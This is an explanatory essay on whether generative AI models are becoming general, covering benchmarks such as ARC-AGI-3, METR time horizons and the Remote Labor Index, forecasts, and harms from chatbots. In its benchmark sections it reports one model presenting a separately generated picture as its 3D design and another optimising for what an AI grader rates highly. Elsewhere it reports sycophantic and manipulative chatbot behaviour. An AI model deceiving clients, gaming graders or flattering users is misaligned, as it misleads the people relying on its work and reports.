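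In September 2026, Trump and the sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence used the word to mean different things. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the UN, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He had just proposed the word as a new name for AI in general. Casar replied that Trump wanted to encourage something experts were warning could kill countless people. The two sides do disagree about policy, since Trump opposes a pause on advanced AI. But his sentence does not show that he wants a machine that exceeds people at nearly everything, because he was using the word for all AI, including tools as ordinary as spam filters.

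Congress could write either meaning into law. In November 2026 the Sanders–Casar proposal was in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. If the bills have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, they lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold both chambers of that Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If it took up both the reintroduced bills and a White House definition based on the executive order, one proposal would treat today's products as superintelligence and the other would make building superintelligence a crime.

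## Whether generative models can be general

The argument that generative models can become general rests on how they are trained. Learning to predict text rewards a model for learning about whatever produced the text, and further training rewards it for solving problems instead of imitating people. Models trained this way keep getting able to handle longer tasks and more kinds of them. If this training can keep improving models until they reach human ability, it could eventually produce a system that matches people at most or all cognitive work.

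People draw three conclusions from this argument. Some say current models are already general. Others say they are not, but that more training of the same kind will make them so. A more cautious view is that a language model will be one component of a general system, working with memory, planning software or parts not yet invented. Each conclusion needs different evidence. For example, a high score from a model with added memory software supports the cautious view but is weaker evidence about the model alone.

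### What a model can learn from text

A model trained to predict moves in a board game can learn more than how to imitate past games. It can memorize common openings, but most games soon reach positions that occur nowhere in its training data. Predicting a legal move is then much easier for a model that keeps track of the board in some form. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 times. The researchers could also read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

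This kind of knowledge helps a model predict, but training does not guarantee that the model will acquire it, because a shortcut may work nearly as well. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). It gave valid directions for ordinary journeys almost every time, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers contained many streets that do not exist. When they closed 1% of the real streets, so that some journeys required detours, its accuracy fell to 67%.

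Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that text alone cannot teach a system what language means. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually takes one person's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

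Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it produced nonsense. Later chatbots give sensible advice, and the Othello experiment shows that a model trained on form alone can recover some facts about what the form describes. Neither result refutes Bender and Koller, since a model can give a good answer without understanding, but most definitions of AGI require only good answers. Their argument also applies only to systems trained on text alone, and developers now also train frontier models on pictures and the results of running code.

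Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that text contains too little about the physical world, and that predicting the next token gives a system no dependable way to predict the results of its actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed adding a world model, a component that predicts those results so that the system can compare plans before acting. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, he said on 22 November 2026 that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, whereas no car can yet drive itself everywhere despite billions of hours of training data. Other X users replied that the teenager had 17 years of earlier experience and that driverless taxis already carry passengers.

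LeCun's example is strong evidence against AGI if the definition includes physical work, as Gubrud's does. It is weaker evidence under definitions limited to cognitive tasks, although learning quickly from little practice is also a cognitive ability.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

The first prominent claim that a language model was becoming general came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had used an early version of the model for months. They argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that it was fair to regard GPT-4 as an early form of AGI, though not yet a complete one.

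"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" avoided standard benchmarks, because GPT-4 might have seen the answers in training. The researchers instead invented tasks that they thought it could not have memorized. They asked it to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would not fall. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, although this version of GPT-4 had been trained only on text. To check that it had not copied the drawing, they removed the code for the horn and asked the model to put it back, which it did in the right place. Other tests covered programming, law, medicine, the use of tools and what people in a story believed.

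The paper also described failures. When asked how many primes lie between 150 and 250, the model answered 13, but it gave all 18 when asked to list them. Bubeck and colleagues blamed the wrong total on next-word prediction, because the model had to give a total before counting.

Critics focused on the method. OpenAI had released a different version of GPT-4, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. It also did not disclose the training data, so nobody could check which tasks were new to the model. The examples were striking but often had no score or human comparison. Bubeck and colleagues themselves called their approach "somewhat subjective and informal". Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity.

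The tests showed that GPT-4 had unusual breadth, which few researchers now dispute. They were much weaker evidence that it was close to human ability across that range. GPT-4 later scored 27% on the ten-domain scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Training on results

Reinforcement learning has since dealt with much of the problem that the prime-number question exposed. Models trained on problems with checkable answers write out their working, so they can list the primes before counting them. An automatic checker also rewards a correct proof or a working program even if no person has written it before, which weakens the idea that a language model can be only as good as the people who wrote its training text.

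Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues let models try each problem many times. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and often overtook them when both had enough attempts. A base model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has about a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. On this view, training mostly helps a model find sooner the solutions it could already find. That is still a large practical gain, since a user without an answer key cannot pick the correct attempt out of 100. Researchers at Nvidia challenged this view in *ProRL* (2025), reporting that longer reinforcement learning let a model solve problems that its base model never solved, however many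 attempts they allowed.

A harder problem is that developers need some way to check the answers. They can run a program or verify a calculation in seconds, but nobody can quickly confirm that a new research direction was a good choice. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results for both kinds of work in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. It also asked the models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

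These are only two tasks, which METR included because they bear on automating AI research. But the results suggest that gains in mathematics and programming do not carry over fully to work that is hard to check. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, found a similar pattern in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one person's impression, but training against an automatic grader could be expected to produce this weakness.

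### Unfamiliar tasks and ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet objects that broad skill may come from broad training data rather than from an ability to handle new kinds of problem. In 2023, the engineer Horace He found some support for this when he tested GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten that were published before its training data ended, but none of ten recent ones.

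Chollet designed his coloured-grid puzzles to exclude this kind of help. Language models did badly on them for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3, a model trained with much more reinforcement learning, reached 75.7% that December. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with Mike Knoop to run the tests, responded with harder ones.

The latest, ARC-AGI-3, replaces puzzles with small turn-based computer games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore to learn what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games and that people can solve all of them. The test measures whether a model finishes and how many actions it needs, so a model cannot do well by trying everything. The human baseline for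 each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes a model each screen of the test and sends back its moves. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, called Provider Adapter.

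The harnesses differ in how much the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, only the notes the model chooses to write carry over through a game. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI turned on these two features.

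The choice of harness mattered more than how long Astra reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

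Astra's lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, and its higher score better describes the product OpenAI can offer. ARC Prize reports both, but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

The result weakens Chollet's objection considerably. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used it to plan sequences of moves. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that such systems cannot model a world or plan in one. But counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game. Chollet's definition also counts experience from before the game, and a frontier model's training includes far more text than any person could read.

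ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Unlike most jobs and research projects, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same result.

### Longer tasks

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

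To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. A simplified version of the curve is:

p = h / (h + t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person and h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is two hours, the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80% chance for a half-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task. METR's actual curve can be steeper or flatter for each model.

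METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and that models usually finish much faster. A model with this horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, and the people doing them have no background knowledge of the project. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

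Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that they are too unreliable to count as general. A 50% success rate does not answer his objection, since few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. In the simplified curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But it finds that the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, and it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. Unreliability may therefore delay these models rather than limit them permanently, at least for this kind of task.

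LeCun has given a mathematical reason to expect a permanent limit on generative models. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step, and no way to recover, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, it would complete 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. The formula is correct, but the assumption that a model can't recover doesn't fit agents that can run their programs, notice a failed test and try again. If errors built up this way, agents would still be unable to complete long software tasks.

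By spring 2026 the best models had become too good for METR's tasks to measure reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours, then on the simplified curve a model with a 16-hour horizon would be expected to complete about 21 of them, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 25. A little luck or a few faulty tasks could produce that four-task difference, even though one horizon is twice the other.

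The November report added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites *The Information* for the main result, which is that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month rate. Kinniment and colleagues note in the full title of their report that these abilities "are getting harder to measure", so the new figure needs some caution too.

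Companies' records of their own work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's rates correspond to a horizon of about three hours in the simplified curve. They also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 25% for writing some of the code that runs models for users.

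Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do at work. He also finds that the gap is widening, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The first complaint in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is also that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Part of the gap arises because METR gives people and models the same instructions, whereas a researcher at OpenAI knows the project and an agent may not. But much paid work depends on this kind of knowledge, so OpenAI's figures are the better guide to what agents can do in a job today, though they also roughly doubled or more in seven months.

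### Whole paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance jobs from many trades, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and 3D design. Its 240 projects come from the freelance site Upwork and have a median price of $200 and a median of 11.5 hours of human work, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

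*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects it was tested on, or six projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that had been judged at that point. All these results are for models older than GPT-6 Astra.

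Short test questions can miss failures like these. One client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a shapeless 3D model and a convincing picture of the finished room. It had made the picture separately with an image generator, so a client who looked only at the picture would have been deceived.

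Some of the improvement comes from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and had a second agent criticize the work until it passed or the money ran out. Human judges were still essential, because an automated judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, while people had accepted 6.25%. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones, partly because it could not use the design programs well enough to inspect the files.

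On METR's tasks, models do worse as the time a human would need increases, and METR's time-horizon method depends on this pattern. On the Remote Labor Index, project length is a poor guide to difficulty, and the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or trying out a video game, which a professional can do quickly. A time horizon measured on software therefore cannot be converted into a general level of ability.

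Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The index also leaves out jobs that consist mostly of dealing with people. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the models tested could not replace most remote workers, but high scores would be weaker evidence that AI could.

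### Whether AGI has arrived

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on this as about the time when AGI was created. He added, "I think it might be about this model", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Both men lead companies that gain from the claim, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test.

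If "general" means only that a system can do many different kinds of task, frontier models have been general for several years. They do not appear to meet the more demanding definitions. Under OpenAI's charter, a system must outperform people at most economically valuable work, and an automation rate of 15.8% is far short of that. Astra would probably do better than Fable 5, but it would have to pass more than three times as many projects as Fable 5 to reach half.

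Extraordinary results in one field do not settle whether generative models can be general either. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to NDTV, Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. Even if other mathematicians confirm the proof, it shows ability only in mathematics, while a superintelligent system would have to exceed people at nearly everything.

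The view that more training of the same kind will be enough has better support. Besides its public tests, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and estimated that using AI in research caused about 80% of the speed-up. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

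All of this concerns tasks with checkable answers. The same kind of training will produce AGI only if skill at those tasks carries over to judgment, or if developers find a way to reward judgment directly. The weak results on METR's two judgment tasks do not rule out either possibility, but nobody has yet shown judgment improving as fast as programming has.

"More of the same" has also become harder to define. The models of 2026 already depend on reinforcement learning, tools and memory software that GPT-4 lacked at its launch. This favours the view that a language model will be one component of a general system, and Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% is the clearest example of how much the other components can add. That view is also the easiest to defend, because it allows for almost any future invention. It would still hold if the missing component were a world model of the kind LeCun proposes,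 even though that model might handle most of the reasoning and leave the language model to do little more than put decisions into words.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of AGI range from this year to the next century, partly because forecasters define it differently. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He defines AGI strictly, as a system with all human cognitive abilities. The problems he says remain include continuous learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning. He has also acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously.

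Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about human-level machines in two ways.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When | What would count |
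|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | September 2026 | About now | Not stated |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | All the cognitive abilities that people have |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About 2035 | Any economically valuable task, at human level or better |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
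| The same survey | 2023 | 50% chance by 2116 | Machines could take over every occupation |

The researchers' two answers are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. A question's wording can therefore shift the predicted date by more than most disagreements between experts do. The survey also predates the models that now solve unfamiliar games and week-long software tasks, so many of the researchers might answer differently today.

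Some forecasts put superintelligence earlier than others put AGI. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that a superintelligent system could be only a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV. That would be late 2027 or early 2028, no later than the earliest date Hassabis gives for AI matching people.

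## Harms attributed to current chatbots

Chatbots can harm people whether or not they count as AGI. Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that chatbots made up, and families have sued OpenAI over the suicides of relatives who confided in ChatGPT. The evidence for such harms ranges from one side's allegations in a lawsuit to judges' findings and studies that measured an effect.

### Two papers from 2021

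Researchers described most of these harms in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models were becoming too big. Its first objection was to their energy use. Developing one translation model by automated search had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person accounts for about five tonnes a year.

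"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objected, second, to the training text. GPT-2's developers collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's US users were men. A model trained on such text picks up the prejudices of the people who wrote it. The collections had also become too large for anyone to document after they were assembled.

A third problem is that readers assume somebody meant a language model's words and will answer for them. Bender and colleagues call such a model a "stochastic parrot", the phrase in the paper's title, because it strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. In one case they cite, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Bender and Gebru, who later criticized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wanted smaller, documented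 datasets and great caution about systems that imitate people.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like conversation, and wider effects on work and the environment. It marked risks as "observed" or "anticipated". *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from many publications, started from this taxonomy, partly because it was among the most cited.

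The team, most of whom worked at DeepMind, deliberately left out superintelligence and anything that depended on abilities several years away. So the separation between chatbot harms and superintelligence in later lists is partly a choice of scope.

### Confident false statements

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as fluently as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of training. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

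In the first stage, a model learns patterns, but some facts don't follow any. Spelling has rules, while a stranger's birthday has to be memorized. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the base model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true. The proof treats the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then:

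err ≥ 2 × err_c − V/E − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_c is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and invalid statements. V/E is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, and δ, which is usually small at this stage, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays V/E is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, roughly 20% or more of the model's own statements about them will be wrong.

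Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, its expected score from guessing is 0.3 points. If a wrong answer scored −1, the expected score would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model would do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) still assumes that even the most sophisticated models routinely hallucinate.

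The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested chatbots on news in 2025. According to ASIS International, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC report found a significant issue in 45% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Journalism.co.uk's headline, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, overstates the 45% result, because a missing source also counted as an issue. Gemini raised the overall rate, as 72% of its answers had sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant.

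*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented material. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 US cases from the database for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) reports that the worldwide total had passed 2,000 by October. More people now use chatbots for legal work and more judges know what to look for, so these counts don't show that chatbots are getting worse.

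A New York federal judge found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He kept filing false citations after she warned him. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), his client lost by default, and in October the judge awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She objected only to the lawyer's refusal to check the AI's output, not to his use of AI.

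It is harder to prove that a false answer caused a physical injury. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. To win, he would normally have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without that advice.

### Emotional dependence and the suicide lawsuits

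Training on human ratings can make a chatbot too agreeable, because people tend to prefer answers that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right, were less willing to make up, and trusted that model more.

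Evidence that chatbots cause loneliness is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate measures how common these conversations are, not whether ChatGPT makes people more or less likely to harm themselves.

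Lawsuits allege that chatbots have done harm in particular cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death, blamed Raine's misuse of it, and claimed that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts dating back to age 11. OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s.

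Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after that change. His parents allege that his conversations with ChatGPT moved from Stoicism to nihilism over months, and that 23 days before his death he asked it directly about ending his life. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want OpenAI to keep children off ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. If their account is right, the earlier safeguard failed.

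The Habibs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced two other suits at the same time, in which adults allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months and left them with psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). Another plaintiff, James Gates, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

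Many of the private California suits are now part of a single coordinated proceeding. Eight states filed their own suits on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states did not wait for federal AI rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Consumer law may give the states an easier case than the families have, because a state can argue, without having to prove what caused any one death, that OpenAI misled parents.

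Settlements also do not establish whether a chatbot caused the harm. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy.

### Deepfakes and synthetic propaganda

Deepfakes are realistic fake pictures, recordings or videos of real people. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy barely covers deepfakes because it excludes image models. In early 2026, users of xAI's Grok had it undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images of a real person without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48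 hours of a valid request.

Good evidence shows that chatbots can change political opinions, at least in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. But the researchers paid people to take part, whereas a propagandist has to get voters' attention first. Nobody has shown that chatbots changed the result of an election.

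### Bias

A model that predicts text accurately will reproduce the prejudices in it. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3 linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time when completing an analogy. Developers now train chatbots not to make such crude statements, but subtler bias remains. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write tens of thousands of résumés. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and it favoured older men when it scored résumés.

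The researchers measured an effect on text and did not follow anyone through a real job application. Discrimination law already covers employers who use such tools. The usual proposals for reducing bias are better training data and regular audits, but an audit can miss a bias its designers did not think to look for, as Bender and colleagues warned.

### Creators and data workers

Authors and artists object that developers trained models on their work without permission or payment, and that the models now compete with them. American rulings have been mixed. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had given too little evidence of lost sales, though he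 thought that training without permission would often be unlawful. The harm to creators' incomes is still mostly a prediction, and they usually seek paid licensing.

Chatbots also depend on people who label data and rate answers. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labelled text to train a filter. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), the labour-rights group Equidem interviewed more than 100 data workers and content moderators in several countries, many of whom described anxiety or depression. The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of this distress the work caused. Campaigners want higher pay, psychological care and the right to organize.

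### Entry-level jobs

Chatbots may reduce hiring of beginners because they are good at the routine writing, coding and customer service that firms give to new staff. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from the largest US payroll company and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall.

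In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The data ruled out an average effect larger than 1% on either.

Both results could be right. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their number reduces the occupation's workforce by only about 1%. The Danish records also come mostly from people who already had jobs, so they provide little information about applicants whom firms never hired. In the American study, other events could also explain the fall, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm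 to account for this, but a firm that is saving money may cut its junior programmers first, even without AI.

### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Weidinger and colleagues were right that making models larger would not be enough to stop false statements. They also anticipated that people would use chatbots as therapists, and they cited a test in which a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to commit suicide. They listed help with cyberattacks as a future risk, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. They forecast some job displacement but little risk of mass unemployment in the short to medium term, which fits both 2025 studies.

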